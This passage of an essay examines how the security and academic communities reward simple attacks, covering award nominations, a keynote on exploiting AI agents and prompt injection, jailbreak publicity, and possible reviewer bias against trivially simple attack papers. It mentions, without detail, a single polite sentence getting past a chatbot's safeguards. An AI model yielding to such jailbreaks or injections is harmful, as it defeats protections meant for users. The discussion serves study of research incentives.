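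The same list includes a conventional flaw nominated for best mobile bug and described as "a simple bug no one thought existed". It let people bypass the PIN on another user's profile in the streaming app JioHotstar. The company's reply was nominated for "Lamest Vendor Response" because it had reportedly dismissed the reports as informative or already known without a proper explanation. Whoever wrote these nominations thought that a simple bug deserved an award and that the company deserved ridicule for dismissing it, but neither nomination shows that the judges agreed.

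Most of the 2026 awards still went to conventional work, such as escaping from a virtual machine. Prestige matters to some winners. V4bel, who won two awards that year for conventional exploits, called the Pwnie "probably the award that motivates me the most".

Some specialists in attacks on AI now speak at academic events. Johann Rehberger gave an hour-long keynote about exploiting AI agents at a security workshop at Stanford (2026), which opened with a session on prompt injection. Rehberger was probably invited more for a long list of published vulnerabilities than for the one-request attack on Claude.

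The programme also lists Nasr, who discovered the "silly" ChatGPT attack, as working for Anthropic. This is only weak evidence of what employers think of simple findings, because it is one career and Nasr has also published many technically demanding papers. The careers of people whose only known work is an easy attack would be better evidence.

Researchers can get attention without going through judges or reviewers by giving an attack a memorable name, as with "EchoLeak" and "Comment and Control". A name helps journalists and customers discuss a flaw, particularly one without a CVE number. But anyone can name an attack, and security companies have a commercial reason to do so, so a name is poor evidence that other experts respect the work.

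Jailbreaks can also attract press coverage without earning respect. Blue41's *jailbreaking playground*, a blog hosted by the Belgian university KU Leuven, says that researchers take pride in jailbreaks and enjoy the media attention, but that companies "do not care about jailbreaking". That claim is too sweeping, since companies offer large bounties for universal jailbreaks, but it is closer to the truth for ordinary ones.

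### Rejected and unwritten papers

Conferences sometimes accept simple attacks, including the one in the ChatGPT extraction paper. But published papers can't show whether such attacks have a fair chance, because most rejected papers leave no public trace. The researchers announced the ChatGPT attack in November 2023, and ICLR accepted a version of the paper for its 2025 conference. Outsiders can't tell whether other conferences rejected it in between or the researchers spent the time improving it.

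Suppose people discover 100 simple attacks in a year that would make equally good papers, and conferences publish ten of them. At least three histories could lead to that result:

| What happened | Papers written | Acceptance rate | Papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers are fair, but most finders have no interest in academic papers | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Reviewers are biased, and everyone submits anyway | 100 | 10% | 10 |
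| Reviewers are fair, but 60 finders expect a rejection and don't write a paper | 40 | 25% | 10 |

ICLR's public reviews could help a researcher recognise reviewer bias against simple attacks, because they would show a low acceptance rate for those papers. The reviews couldn't distinguish between the other two cases, in which nobody wrote the papers. The researcher would have to ask the people who found the attacks why they didn't write a paper.

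Authors may also disguise simple attacks as complicated ones. Suppose a student finds that one polite sentence gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and worries that reviewers will find this trivial. The student writes a program that generates thousands of variations, adds equations and reports that the best variation works 4% more often than the original. The published paper appears to describe a sophisticated attack, so a count of simple attacks at conferences would miss it.

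A conference could test for this incentive by preparing two versions of the same paper, one presenting the sentence alone and the other adding the program and equations, and randomly assigning them to reviewers who had agreed to take part in a study. Both versions would need the same evidence of harm and comparison with earlier work. If the longer version scored higher even though the program added almost nothing, authors would have a good reason to hide how simple their attacks are.
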